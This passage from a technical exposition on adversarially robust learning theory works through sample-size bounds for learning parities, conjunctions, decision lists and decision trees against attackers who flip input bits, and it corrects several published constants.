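Rare features are another difficulty, because most words in a large vocabulary appear in very few emails. If a word appears in one email in 10,000, α is at least 9,999, and the guaranteed fraction of inputs on which two variables differ falls to 1 in 10,000. Telling them apart with 99% confidence may then take about 46,000 examples instead of 17. For a conjunction of k literals, the bound (1 + α)^(−k) soon becomes useless as k grows. Results in this area usually treat α as a constant, but it can enter the sample size through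 a large exponent.

A sample can give a lower bound on α but cannot confirm an upper bound. If the rarer value of a bit has frequency f, either overall or among inputs that share certain other bits, then α is at least (1 − f)/f, up to sampling error. Confirming an upper bound for 1,000-bit inputs would require checking the condition on all 2^1000 strings, which is impossible with any realistic sample. In 2021, Gourdeau and colleagues left open whether a weaker assumption would suffice for efficient robust learning. For continuous inputs, log-concave distributions such as the Gaussian play a similar role.

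### Parities

The output of a parity function changes whenever a variable in its set is flipped. Two different parities therefore have exact-in-the-ball risk 1 against each other, under any distribution and any budget of at least 1. On any input where they agree, the attacker can make them disagree by flipping a variable that belongs to only one of the two sets. By the inequality above, a hypothesis with risk below 1/2 against one parity has risk above 1/2 against every other, so learning a parity robustly requires identifying it exactly.

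Robustly learning parities is no harder than ordinary learning under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution. Two distinct parities disagree when an odd number of the variables that belong to only one of their sets are 1. If all but one of these variables are fixed, the last one determines whether the parities disagree, and it takes the value that makes them disagree with probability at least 1/(1 + α). Any two distinct parities therefore disagree with at least this probability, so a proper learner that achieves ordinary error below 1/(1 + α) must have found the true parity. Its output is then robust against any budget, including n.

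There are 2^1000 parities over 1,000 variables. With α = 3, each wrong parity agrees with a random example with probability at most 3/4, so 2,426 examples are enough to rule out every wrong parity with probability at least 99%. Under the uniform distribution, 1,007 examples are enough.

Finding the right parity also takes polynomial time. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns indicate which variables are in the parity, and Gaussian elimination solves the system.

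Gaussian elimination needs correct labels because it adds equations together, so a few wrong labels quickly spoil the result. According to *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024), learning parities with randomly corrupted labels is one of the longest-standing challenges in learning theory, and no known algorithm takes substantially fewer than 2^(n/log n) steps. Awasthi and colleagues observe that the problem becomes easy if the learner can ask for the labels of strings that differ from its examples in one bit.

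For most classes, robust learning does not require exact learning when the attacker's budget ρ is small. If a hypothesis is wrong on a string z, the attacker can reach z from every input within ρ flips, so the risk is at least the probability of the ball B(z) of these inputs. Under the uniform distribution with n = 1000 and ρ = 3, this ball is a negligible fraction of all strings, and an isolated mistake adds almost nothing to the risk. With ρ = n/2, every ball has probability at least 1/2, so a robust learner must find the true rule exactly, whatever the class.

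Conjunctions lie between these extremes. Two conjunctions of 20 variables each, with no variable in common, differ on only about two in a million uniformly random inputs. An ordinary learner can therefore output one in place of the other with little error, but a robust learner can do so only if the attacker's budget is too small to reach the inputs on which they differ.

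## Finding how many examples a given budget demands

A budget of 10 is large enough for an attacker to exploit the difference between two conjunctions, c₁ and c₂, that have 20 variables each and none in common. Under uniform inputs, each is true on about one input in a million, so a sample of 100,000 examples will probably contain no positive example of either and fail to distinguish them. But a random input has, on average, only ten of the 20 variables of c₁ equal to 0. From more than half of all inputs, the attacker can make c₁ true with ten flips, and c₂ almost always stays false.

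Two lower bounds rest on this observation. In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that if ρ grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough to ρ-robustly learn monotone conjunctions under uniform inputs. In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that for any constant κ < 2 and all large enough n, a learner needs at least 2^(κρ) examples for a budget of ρ. Both results apply to learners with any running time and any form of hypothesis, so they also hold for every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, including decision lists, k-CNF formulas and halfspaces.

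### The proof with ten flips

The proof uses the two-candidate method from the previous section, which shows that any learner has an average risk of at least pr/2. Here p is the probability that c₁ and c₂ label the whole sample identically, and r is their risk against each other.

A random input satisfies each rule with probability 2^(−20). With m = 2^17 = 131,072 examples, the chance that no example satisfies either rule is (1 − 2^(−20))^(2m), about e^(−1/4) or 0.78. When this happens, every label is 0 whichever rule is true, so p is at least 0.78.

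To find r, let a and b be the numbers of zeros among the variables of c₁ and of c₂. If a is at most 10 and b is at least 1, the attacker turns the a zeros into ones, which makes c₁ true and leaves c₂ false. The same attack works with the two rules exchanged. If a and b are both 0, both rules are true, and flipping one variable makes one of them false. The attacker therefore fails only when a and b are both at least 11. These two events are independent and each has probability 0.412, so r = 1 − 0.412² ≈ 0.83.

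Since 0.78 × 0.83 / 2 is about 0.32, any learner with 131,072 examples has an average risk of at least 0.32 on at least one of the two rules.

The elimination learner does worse than this. On an all-negative sample it keeps all n variables. Its ordinary error is below one in a million, but its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.59 against either rule, because the attacker can change 59% of inputs so that the true rule outputs 1. A learner that knew the target was c₁ or c₂ could pick one at random. Its risk would be 0 if it guessed right and 0.83 if it guessed wrong, for an average of 0.415, the lowest possible on an all-negative sample. A real learner doesn't know this, and with n = 1000 there are more than 10⁴¹ monotone conjunctions of 20 variables, so a guess would almost certainly be wrong.

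The difficulty is specific to the exact-in-the-ball risk. The rule that always outputs 0 has a constant-in-the-ball risk below one in a million here.

### Extending the proof to any budget

For a general budget, the two conjunctions have 2ρ variables each, so n must be at least 4ρ. The chance of an all-negative sample is (1 − 2^(−2ρ))^(2m). With m = 2^(κρ) examples this is about

exp(−2 · 2^(−(2−κ)ρ)).

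If κ < 2, the exponent shrinks towards 0 as ρ grows, and the probability tends to 1. More than ρ of 2ρ fair coin flips come up 0 with probability just under 1/2, so the attacker fails with probability below 1/4, and the risk r is above 3/4 for every ρ. The learner's average risk on one of the two rules is therefore at least about 3/8 once ρ is large.

At κ = 2, the chance of an all-negative sample is about e^(−2), or 0.14, and the bound on the average risk drops to only about 0.05. For larger κ, the argument quickly becomes useless because the sample probably contains positive examples of both rules.

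How large ρ must be depends on κ. The published proof requires the sample to be all negative with probability at least 1/2, which holds when ρ is at least about 1.53/(2 − κ). Gourdeau and colleagues give ρ ≥ 2 as sufficient for κ = 1 and ρ ≥ 6 for κ = 1.7. By the same formula, κ = 1.9 needs ρ ≥ 16. The input only needs enough bits to fit the two conjunctions, so, as Gourdeau notes, the theorem also covers a constant budget if the constant is large enough.

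The 2019 proof uses the same pair of rules, but with length l growing faster than log n and a budget of l/2. A sample of n^a examples contains an input that satisfies either rule with probability at most 2n^a/2^l. This tends to 0 for every constant a, because 2^l grows faster than every polynomial in n.

The 2022 bound leads to the same conclusion. If ρ = c·log₂ n for a constant c, then 2^(κρ) equals n^(κc), which is polynomial. If ρ grows faster than log n, the bound grows faster than any polynomial in n. With n = 1024, a budget of log₂ n is 10 flips and gives a bound of n^1.7, or 131,072, while a budget of (log₂ n)² is 100 flips and gives a bound of 2^170.

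The role of log n comes from the definition of efficient learning, which requires a polynomial sample size. Gourdeau and colleagues call it an artefact of that requirement. For a fixed data set, the bound implies that m examples are not enough against a budget of (log₂ m)/1.7 or more. A million examples cannot guarantee robustness against 12 flips, nor a billion against 18. Each extra flip multiplies the number of examples the bound requires by more than three.

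### Comparison with ordinary learning

The table compares the bound for κ = 1.7 with the counting bound from the first section, which is about 7,000 examples for n = 1000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The last column gives pr/2. With this many examples, no learner can keep its average risk below that value on both rules.

| Budget ρ | 2^(1.7ρ) examples | Enough for ordinary learning | Unavoidable average risk |
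|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 362 | 7,000 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 131,072 | 7,000 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 17 billion | 7,000 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 2.3 quadrillion | 7,000 | 0.40 |

On uniform inputs, robust learning against five flips takes more examples than ordinary learning, even though the bound in the first row is smaller than the figure for ordinary learning. That figure, 7,000 examples, is enough for every distribution, while the lower bound concerns only uniform inputs. On uniform inputs, with the same n, ε and δ, the elimination learner needs only about 180 examples. If the true conjunction has four or more variables, it is true on at most 1/16 of inputs, and the learner errs only on those. If it has three or fewer, each superfluous variable survives a random example with probability at most 15/16, and after 180 examples the chance that any of them is left is below 1%. So with 362 examples and five flips, a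 learner can have small ordinary error on every conjunction and still have an average robust risk of at least 0.21 on some of them.

The comparison also favours ordinary learning in the distribution-free case as n grows. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that the robust bound grows faster than n once the budget exceeds ½ log n, whereas the number of examples needed for ordinary learning grows in proportion to n.

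### Which accuracy and confidence levels the bound excludes

A learner that keeps its risk below ε with probability above 1 − δ has an average risk below ε + δ, because the risk is at most 1. The lower bound on the average risk therefore rules out certain combinations of ε and δ.

The published proof uses conservative bounds of at least 1/2 for the probability of an all-negative sample and above 5/12 for the risk between the two rules, which give an average risk of 5/48, or about 0.104. This excludes every learner with ε + δ below this value, such as one with ε = δ = 0.05, but not one that guarantees only ε = 0.2. Replacing 5/12 with the true value, which is above 3/4, raises the limit on ε + δ to 3/16, or about 0.19.

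The limits are even higher for a particular budget. On an all-negative sample, the learner's risks against c₁ and c₂ add up to at least r, so at least one of them is at least r/2. With ρ = 10 and 131,072 examples, the risk for one of the two rules is at least 0.41 with probability at least 0.39, so the learner cannot achieve even ε = 0.4 with δ = 0.35.

The expression 2^(κρ) understates how many examples a high-accuracy learner needs because it does not contain ε. Gourdeau and colleagues leave open how the lower bound should depend on ε, on the log-Lipschitz constant α and on the length k of the tests in a decision list. Longer conjunctions show part of the dependence on ε. Suppose c₁ and c₂ have 30 variables each and the budget is still 10. The attacker can now reach a point where the two rules disagree from only 9.6% of inputs, but each rule is true on just one input in a billion. With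 2^28 examples, about 268 million, the sample is all negative with probability 0.61, and the average risk is at least 0.029. A learner with ε = δ = 0.01 therefore needs more than 268 million examples to withstand ten flips, about 2,000 times the figure in the table.

The same calculation shows how the number of examples needed depends on α. Suppose the budget is 9 and each bit is independently 1 with probability 1/4, so that α = 3. Spam filters work with bits like these, which are usually 0. Take two conjunctions of 12 variables, each true on one input in 17 million. For each conjunction, on average nine of its 12 variables are 0 in a random input. With 2^21 examples, about two million, the sample is all negative with probability 0.78, and the two rules have risk 0.85 against each other. Under uniform inputs, a budget of 9 gives the same probability of an all-negative sample at 2^15, or 32,768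 examples, so making ones rarer multiplies the requirement by 64.

The lower bound applies to typical conjunctions of the relevant length, not just a few unusual ones. If we choose the disjoint pair at random, every 20-variable conjunction is equally likely to appear in it, and the bound of 0.32 holds for every pair. A learner with 131,072 examples that faces an attacker with ten flips therefore has an average risk of at least 0.32 over all monotone conjunctions of 20 variables. Short conjunctions are easier because positive examples are common, so the learner can find the exact rule. Very long conjunctions are also easier because the attacker can seldom make them true with ten flips.

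### Bounds from isoperimetry

Earlier, in 2018, Diochnos and colleagues proved that robustness under uniform inputs is limited, whatever the true rule and the hypothesis. If the hypothesis has an ordinary error of 0.01, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits can raise the risk to 1/2, and one who can flip 2.34√n bits can raise it to 0.99. These constants hold for large n, while 1.52 and 3.04 hold for every n. For n = 1000, the large-n budgets are 37 and 74 flips.

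The proof rests on an isoperimetric inequality, a lower bound on how fast a set grows when its neighbours are added. In the hypercube, the neighbours of a set are the strings one bit flip away from it. Harper proved in 1966 that Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones, grow most slowly among sets of a given size. The attacker succeeds on an input if the budget is enough to reach the error region, the set of strings on which the hypothesis and the true rule disagree. Whatever its shape, this region grows at least as fast as a Hamming ball with the same probability.

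The constant 1.17 comes from how fast the ball grows. The number of ones in a random string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. A ball with probability 0.01 consists of the strings whose number of ones is at least 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.17√n, below the mean. Each flip adds one to the ball's radius, so after 1.17√n flips it contains half of all strings. For an initial error of μ, √(n·ln(1/μ)/2) flips are always enough to reach a risk of 1/2.

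This result applies to a hypothesis that already has some error and does not give the number of examples a learner needs to reduce that error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) added that step in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*. For a sample of m examples, they choose two rules from the class that disagree on a fraction of inputs just below 1/(100m). For conjunctions, one such pair is x₁ ∧ … ∧ x_(k−1) and the same conjunction with x_k added, which differ on a fraction 2^(−k) of uniform inputs. With probability at least 0.99, the sample contains no input on which the two rules differ. If one of the two rules is the target, the learner's hypothesis can then be wrong on at least half of the inputs where they differ, so its ordinary error can be of order 1/m or more. The isoperimetric inequality converts this error into a high risk under an attacker with a budget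 of order √(n·ln m).

Solving for m gives a lower bound of 2^(aρ²/n) examples for some constant a > 0. When ρ is below √n, the exponent is less than a and the bound is trivial. The bound exceeds every polynomial only if ρ grows faster than √(n log n). Diochnos and colleagues left open the exact budget at which the requirement becomes super-polynomial. For monotone conjunctions under uniform inputs, the 2^(κρ) bound is super-polynomial for any budget growing faster than log n, and polynomially many examples suffice for budgets up to order log n.

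### Why isoperimetry gives the weaker bound

The isoperimetric argument uses only the size of the error region, so it must allow for the least favourable shape, a ball. When a learner confuses one conjunction with another, the error region is not a ball. The inputs that satisfy a conjunction of 20 variables form a subcube, a set of strings in which those 20 bits are fixed and the others are free.

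When n = 1000, a subcube with 20 fixed bits has probability about one in a million, as does the ball of strings with at most about 425 ones. A random string has about ten of the 20 fixed bits wrong, so ten flips are enough to reach the subcube from 59% of strings. A random string has about 500 ones, so reaching the ball from half of all strings takes about 75 flips. With n = 100,000, a ball of the same probability requires about 750 flips, but the subcube still requires ten because the free bits do not matter.

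The lower bounds on sample size differ accordingly. For uniform inputs, working out the constants in the argument of Diochnos and colleagues shows that a risk below 1/2 requires more than e^(2ρ²/n)/400 examples. With n = 1000, this bound exceeds one example only when the budget ρ reaches 55 flips, and it is about 1.2 million at 100 flips. The bound 2^(1.7ρ) is already 131,072 at ten flips and reaches 2^170, or about 10⁵¹, at 100 flips.

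Applying the isoperimetric argument to subcubes may not repair it. The learner can output any function, so its error region can be an arbitrary half of the inputs on which the two rules differ, and that half might grow more slowly than the whole. The two-candidate inequality avoids this problem because it depends only on the region where the two rules differ, whatever the learner outputs, and the rules can be chosen freely in the proof.

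The isoperimetric bound is numerically weaker but covers far more cases. It applies to every product distribution on bit strings, to Gaussian inputs with Euclidean distance, and to any class that contains pairs of rules at all the required small distances from each other, such as halfspaces under Gaussian inputs. It also rules out even much weaker guarantees. The theorem holds for ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.49, so above the threshold the attacker succeeds on nearly every input, whereas the lower bound on average risk from the pair of disjoint conjunctions is at most about 0.4. The figure of 0.9 assumes a deterministic hypothesis. If the hypothesis may label inputs randomly, guessing already achieves a risk of 0.5, so Diochnos and colleagues prove the bound for ε = 0.49 instead.

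The paper also treats hybrid attacks, in which an adversary first removes some training examples and later alters the test inputs. The remaining labels are still correct. An adversary who can remove any fixed inverse-polynomial fraction of the examples, such as 1/n^10, and has a test-time budget of about √n flips, up to logarithmic factors, can make robust learning impossible with any amount of data. For conjunctions, the argument with two disjoint rules needs far fewer flips. If the adversary deletes every training example that satisfies c₁ or c₂, the two conjunctions of 20 variables, it removes about two examples in every million. The remaining sample is all negative, however large it is, and an attacker with ten flips can then keep the learner's average risk at 0.41 or more on one of the two rules.

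## Learning against a logarithmic budget

The lower bound 2^(κρ) remains polynomial when the attacker's budget is of order log n, so it does not rule out an efficient robust learner. In 2021, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that polynomially many examples are enough for 1-decision lists, for 2-decision lists, and for k-decision lists whose tests contain no negated variables. In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues extended this to k-decision lists for every fixed k. Both results assume an α-log-Lipschitz distribution with constant α. The learner is Rivest's greedy algorithm, run on far more data than ordinary learning requires.

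### A smaller error target

The ordinary error is the probability of the error region, the set of strings on which the hypothesis h and the true rule c disagree. The exact-in-the-ball risk is the probability of that region's expansion, the set of strings within ρ bit flips of it. If tiny error regions have small expansions for a given class, a learner can achieve robustness by making its ordinary error tiny.

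A crude version of this argument works for every class. Each string in the error region adds at most one Hamming ball to the expansion, and under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution each string in that ball is at most α^ρ times as likely as its centre. The robust risk is therefore at most |B|·α^ρ times the ordinary error, where |B| is the number of strings in a ball. |B| is at most (n + 1)^ρ, which is polynomial in n when the budget ρ is constant. So any efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently robustly learnable against a constant number of flips under these distributions.

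With ρ = log₂ n, the size of the ball grows faster than any polynomial in n. For n = 1024 and ρ = 10, the ball contains about 3.4 × 10²³ strings, so under uniform inputs, guaranteeing a robust risk of at most 0.1 from the ball's size alone would require an ordinary error of about 3 × 10^(−25). A proof of a polynomial bound therefore has to use the shape of the error region.

### 1-decision lists

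The proof for 1-decision lists first shows that if the ordinary error is small, h and c must agree near the top of both lists. It then shows that the attacker can rarely push an input far down either list.

An input exits a decision list at the first test it passes. Suppose some string exits c at position i and h at position j, where i and j are at most d, and the two outputs differ. Any string with the same values on the variables in the first i tests of c and the first j tests of h exits at the same positions, so c and h differ on it too. Under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution, any set of at most 2d bits takes a given pattern with probability at least (1 + α)^(−2d). So if the ordinary error is below (1 + α)^(−2d), the lists agree on every string that exits both by depth d.

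The attacker then has to push the input past depth d in one of the lists, which means making d particular literals true at once (the negations of the first d tests). Write η = 1/(1 + α). According to the lemma of Gourdeau and colleagues, the attacker can make a conjunction of d literals true from at most a fraction ε of inputs, provided that

d ≥ (4/η²)·ln(1/ε) and d ≥ 2ρ/η.

To prove it, go through the literals one at a time and let Xᵢ be 1 if the i-th is true. Whatever the earlier literals were, Xᵢ is 1 with probability at most 1 − η. Define

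Z_k = X₁ + … + X_k − k(1 − η).

This sequence is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, never exceeds its current value. The attacker succeeds only if at least d − ρ literals are already true, which requires Z_d ≥ ηd − ρ. Since d ≥ 2ρ/η, this means Z_d ≥ ηd/2.

For a supermartingale with steps of size at most 1, the textbook form of Azuma's inequality bounds the probability of climbing by λ in d steps by exp(−λ²/2d). With λ = ηd/2 this is exp(−η²d/8), which is at most ε only when d ≥ (8/η²)·ln(1/ε). The published proof uses this constant 8, but the lemma states 4. The lemma is still correct because each step is either η or −(1 − η), two values exactly 1 apart. For steps confined to an interval of length 1, the inequality improves to exp(−2λ²/d) = exp(−η²d/2), so even d ≥ (2/η²)·ln(1/ε) is enough.

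The learner chooses d so that, in each list, the attacker gets past depth d with probability at most ε/2. It then runs Rivest's algorithm with error target (1 + α)^(−2d), which is polynomial in 1/n and ε because d grows like log n + log(1/ε).

### What the recipe costs

For n = 1024, ρ = 10, ε = 0.1 and uniform inputs, η = 1/2. The lemma requires d to be at least 40 for the budget and at least 16·ln 20 ≈ 47.9 for the accuracy, so d = 48. The ordinary error must then be below 2^(−96), or about 10^(−29), which takes about 10³³ examples by the counting bound for decision lists. At this size the polynomial bound is worse than the crude ball count, which only required an error below 3 × 10^(−25). The polynomial bound becomes better as n grows with ε fixed, because its error target shrinks like n^(−8), while the ball count's target shrinks faster than any polynomial.

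In general, the budget alone requires a sample of about (1 + α)^(4(1+α)ρ). Equivalently, Gourdeau and colleagues state that a learner with r examples can withstand ln r / (4(1 + α)·ln(1 + α)) flips. With a billion examples, this guarantees robustness to three flips at α = 1 and none at α = 3.

Much of this overhead comes from the proof technique. Under uniform inputs, the exact binomial probability of passing depth 30 with ten flips is 0.049, so d = 30 is enough and the target rises to 2^(−60).

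Counting literals separately for each disagreement gives a still better bound. The strings that exit c at position i and h at position j form a subcube fixed by t literals, which has probability 2^(−t). If the ordinary error is below 2^(−46), every such subcube on which the outputs differ has t ≥ 47, and at most 0.005% of inputs can reach it with ten flips. There are at most 33² = 1,089 pairs of positions within the first 33, and the attacker passes depth 33 in a given list with probability 0.018, so the total risk is below 0.09. The learner still needs about 10¹⁸ examples by the counting bound. However, as ρ grows with ε fixed, the exponent in this argument is 2ρ plus lower-order terms, compared with 8ρ in the published bound.

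### A direct bound for conjunctions

For monotone conjunctions, Gourdeau gives a separate proof that analyses the elimination learner directly. This learner errs only on inputs that satisfy the target conjunction, so an attacker must reach such an input to cause an error. If the target is long, the attacker can rarely do this, however poor the hypothesis is. If it is short, positive examples are common enough for the learner to find the target exactly.

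With ρ = 10 and uniform inputs, the attacker can make a conjunction of l variables true if at most ten of them are 0, which has probability 0.124 for l = 27 and 0.092 for l = 28. A learner can therefore achieve ε = 0.1 on any target conjunction of 28 or more variables without seeing any data, by outputting the conjunction of all 1,024 variables.

A random example deletes a given superfluous variable if the true rule is 1 and that variable is 0. For l ≤ 27, this has probability at least 2^(−28), so after 2²⁸·ln(n/δ) examples, the chance that any superfluous variable remains is at most δ. This is 3.1 billion examples for δ = 0.01 and 3.7 billion for δ = 0.001.

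The two-candidate method gives a lower bound on the sample size for the same ε and δ. It uses two disjoint conjunctions of 27 variables each. From 23% of inputs, flipping up to ten bits can reach a point where the two conjunctions disagree, so after an all-negative sample any hypothesis has risk above 0.1 for at least one of them as the target. The learner therefore fails on one of the two with probability at least half the chance of an all-negative sample. For δ = 0.01, that chance must be at most 2%, which requires 262 million examples.

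The table repeats both calculations for other budgets, with n = 1024, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and uniform inputs.

| Budget ρ | Longest conjunction learned exactly | Examples that are enough | Examples any learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1,500 | 120 |
| 3 | 11 | 47,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.5 million | 64,000 |
| 7 | 20 | 24 million | 2.1 million |
| 10 | 27 | 3.1 billion | 262 million |

The two columns differ by a factor of about 12 to 24, mostly because of the ln(n/δ) factor needed to remove all superfluous variables at once. A billion examples are enough to learn robustly against nine bit flips.

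For a general budget, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the attacker fails with probability at least 1 − ε once the conjunction has

l = 2ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/ε)) + 2·ln(1/ε)

variables. The elimination learner therefore needs at most 2^(l+1)·ln(n/δ) examples. With ε fixed and ρ growing, the exponent is 2ρ plus lower-order terms. The lower bound 2^(κρ) holds for every κ < 2, so the two agree on the constant in the exponent. For ρ = log₂ n the sample size is n², up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. Conjunctions with negated literals need only ln(2n/δ) in place of ln(n/δ).

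If the bits are independent but not uniform, the exponent depends on how rare the true rule's literals are. A literal that is true with probability q adds 1 − q to the expected number of flips the attacker needs and log₂(1/q) to the exponent. The exponent grows most per flip when the literals are as rare as allowed, with q = 1/(1 + α). The sample size is then about (1 + α)^((1+α)ρ/α), up to lower-order terms. This is 2^(2ρ) at α = 1 and about 2^(2.7ρ) at α = 3. For large α, each extra flip the attacker is allowed multiplies the sample size by about 1 + α, or 10,000 for words that appear in one email in 10,000. When the bits may also be correlated, the bound in Gourdeau's proof is much larger, about (1 + α)^(2(1+α)ρ).

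### Why longer tests need a new argument

In ordinary learning, k-decision lists reduce to 1-decision lists. The learner creates a new bit for every conjunction of at most k literals, which turns a k-decision list over the old bits into a 1-decision list over the new ones. This reduction fails when an attacker can flip bits, because the theorem for 1-decision lists tolerates a number of flips only logarithmic in the number of bits, and flipping one old bit can change many more new bits than that. With n = 1024 and k = 2, there are about 2.1 million new bits, and log₂ of that is about 21, but flipping one old bit changes 2,048 of them.

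Gourdeau and colleagues add that the new bits still have a log-Lipschitz distribution, with a larger constant. This holds only when the tests share no variables. The bits for x₁ ∧ x₂ and ¬x₁ ∧ x₃ can never both be 1, so some strings over the full set of new bits have probability zero.

The replacement argument describes each disagreement by a formula. For example, if a list begins "if x₁ ∧ x₂, output 1; else if x₃ ∧ x₄, output 0", the inputs that exit at its second test are those that satisfy (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄, a 2-CNF formula. Similarly, the inputs that exit c at position i and h at position j are those that satisfy a k-CNF formula. The error region is the union of these sets of inputs over the pairs (i, j) for which the two outputs differ, and there are polynomially many such pairs. The remaining step is to show that if such a formula is very rarely true, an attacker with log n flips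 can seldom make it true.

### Covers and resolution

For 1-decision lists, a rarely true formula must contain many literals. A 2-CNF formula, however, can be long and still be true half the time. For example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ … ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₁₀₀) is true whenever x₁ = 1. The 2021 proof therefore uses the size of a formula's smallest cover, where a cover is a set of literals that includes at least one from each clause.

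A formula is true whenever every literal in one of its covers is true. A formula with a cover of s literals therefore holds with probability at least (1 + α)^(−s), so a rarely true formula cannot have a small cover. If no cover has size s, then by a theorem on hypergraphs there are at least s/k clauses, no two of which share a literal. Discarding some of these leaves at least s/(k(k + 1)) clauses, no two of which share a variable. Each flip changes the truth value of at most one of these clauses, and each clause is false with probability at least (1 + α)^(−k) whatever the truth values of the others. The supermartingale lemma therefore applies again, with clauses in place of literals and η = (1 + α)^(−k).

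This argument has a gap because a cover can contradict itself. The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) has the cover {x₁, ¬x₁}, which no input satisfies. Resolution, a rule of logic that derives f ∨ f′ from the clauses p ∨ f and ¬p ∨ f′, fixes this. In the example, it gives x₂ ∨ x₃. Adding this clause does not change which inputs satisfy the formula, but {x₁, ¬x₁} no longer covers it.

If a formula contains every clause that resolution can derive from it, a minimal cover never contains both p and ¬p. If it did, then because the cover is minimal, the formula would have a clause p ∨ f that the cover meets only at p, and a clause ¬p ∨ f′ that it meets only at ¬p. The formula would then also contain the derived clause f ∨ f′, which has no literal from the cover, contradicting the fact that a cover meets every clause.

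Resolution can also lengthen clauses. Resolving two clauses of two literals gives a clause of at most two, but resolving x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ with ¬x₁ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ gives a clause of four, and repeated steps can make the length depend on n. Since k appears in the exponent of the sample size, the bound would then no longer be polynomial. In monotone lists, whose tests have no negated variables, positive literals appear only in one-literal clauses, so resolution only shortens clauses. The 2021 theorem therefore covers k = 2 and monotone lists but no others.

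The final calculation in that theorem sets η to 1/(1 + α), although its own lemma requires 1/(1 + α)^k. Gourdeau's thesis keeps this value and concludes that for monotone lists the degree of the polynomial grows only polynomially in k. With the correct η, the degree contains the factor (1 + α)^(2k), which is exponential in k.

For k = 2 and uniform inputs, the corrected sample size grows roughly like n^1600. With n = 1024 and ε = 0.1, the proof requires an ordinary error of about 2^(−17,000). A single string has probability 2^(−1024), so the learner would have to find the true rule exactly. The requirement is weaker than exact learning only above about 25,000 input bits.

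### Induction on the length of clauses

The 2022 proof avoids resolution and covers every fixed k. Its main theorem concerns a k-CNF formula φ under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution. There are constants C₁ to C₄, depending only on α and k, such that if φ is true with probability below

C₁·ε^(C₂)·min(ε^(C₃), n^(−C₄)),

then the attacker can make φ true with log n flips from at most a fraction ε of inputs.

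The proof is by induction on k. The case k = 1 is the lemma about conjunctions. For larger k, collect clauses of φ that share no variables until no more can join, and set

M = max((4/η²)·ln(1/ε), (2/η)·log n), with η = (1 + α)^(−k).

If the collection has at least M clauses, the attacker fails by the supermartingale lemma. If it has fewer, its clauses contain fewer than kM variables in total. Every other clause shares a variable with the collection, since otherwise the collection would include it. Fixing the values of these variables therefore satisfies or shortens every clause, leaving a (k − 1)-CNF formula. So φ splits into one such formula for each setting of the variables. Each is true at most as often as φ, and the induction hypothesis applies to each, with ε divided by the number of settings.

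That number has to stay polynomial, but the published proof miscounts it as at most 2^k times the larger of (1/ε)^(4/η²) and n^(2/η). In fact, kM variables have 2^(kM) settings, so k should multiply the exponent. For example, with k = 2, uniform inputs, ε = 0.1 and n = 1024, M is about 147. Then 147 disjoint clauses of two variables have 3¹⁴⁷ ≈ 2²³³ settings, even after leaving out those that falsify a clause, while the published bound is only about 2²¹⁵. The thesis repeats the same count.

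The theorem survives, because 2^(kM) is still polynomial in n and 1/ε when k and α are fixed. The effect on the degree is less obvious. Gourdeau and colleagues state a degree of O(8^k·(1 + α)^(2k²)) in 1/ε and k times that in n. Besides the count, their constants lose a factor of 2 in the exponent of n and a factor of ln(1 + α) in the case k = 1. Redoing the recursion with all three corrections gives a degree in 1/ε of about

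4·ln(1 + α)·(4·ln 2)^(k−1)·k!·(1 + α)^(k²+k).

For every k ≥ 2, this is smaller than the published expression. To simplify its last step, the published proof uses the value of η for level k at every lower level, and this overestimate more than offsets the errors, so the stated degrees remain valid upper bounds. For k = 2 and uniform inputs, the corrected recursion gives a degree of about 1,000 in 1/ε and 6,000 in n, while the published expression gives 16,384 for 1/ε.

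These bounds establish that the sample size is polynomial, but they are too large to help anyone choose one. A bound of n^6000 is below 2^n, the number of possible inputs, only when n is above about 100,000. How many samples longer tests require is unknown. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that a learner designed for robustness might need much less data than an ordinary learner with a smaller error target.

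### Decision trees

The argument for 1-decision lists carries over to decision trees, which test one variable at each internal node and branch on its value until they reach a leaf with an output. Suppose two trees have m nodes in total, and let d be the larger of (4/η²)·ln(m/ε) and 2ρ/η. If their ordinary error is below (1 + α)^(−2d), the trees agree on every string that reaches a leaf of depth at most d in both. The attacker can reach any given deeper leaf from at most a fraction ε/m of inputs, and there are at most m such leaves, so the robust risk is at most ε. The 2021 paper had d in place of 2d in the exponent, which Gourdeau corrected in the thesis because two paths of length d can fix 2d different bits.

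The theorem relates two kinds of error but does not provide a learning algorithm. Nobody knows whether decision trees are efficiently PAC-learnable from random examples. Gourdeau and colleagues point to special cases with known algorithms, such as O'Donnell and Servedio's 2007 algorithm for monotone decision trees under uniform inputs. The theorem also requires the hypothesis to be a tree of moderate size, so it helps only with algorithms that output such a tree.

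### Does every learnable class tolerate log n flips?

Parities, conjunctions and decision lists can all be robustly learned against log n bit flips under uniform inputs. In 2021, Gourdeau and colleagues asked whether the same is true of every efficiently PAC-learnable class. The 2022 paper and the thesis leave the question open, though the 2022 paper notes that all the classes studied so far suggest the answer is yes.

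A class with only two rules shows that the answer is no. One rule always outputs 0. The other, f, uses a Hamming code, a set of strings of length 2^r − 1 such that every string of that length is within one bit flip of a member. A string is in the code if the positions of its 1s, written in binary and added bit by bit modulo 2, sum to zero. If the sum is some other number j, flipping the bit at position j makes it zero. One string in 2^r belongs to the code.

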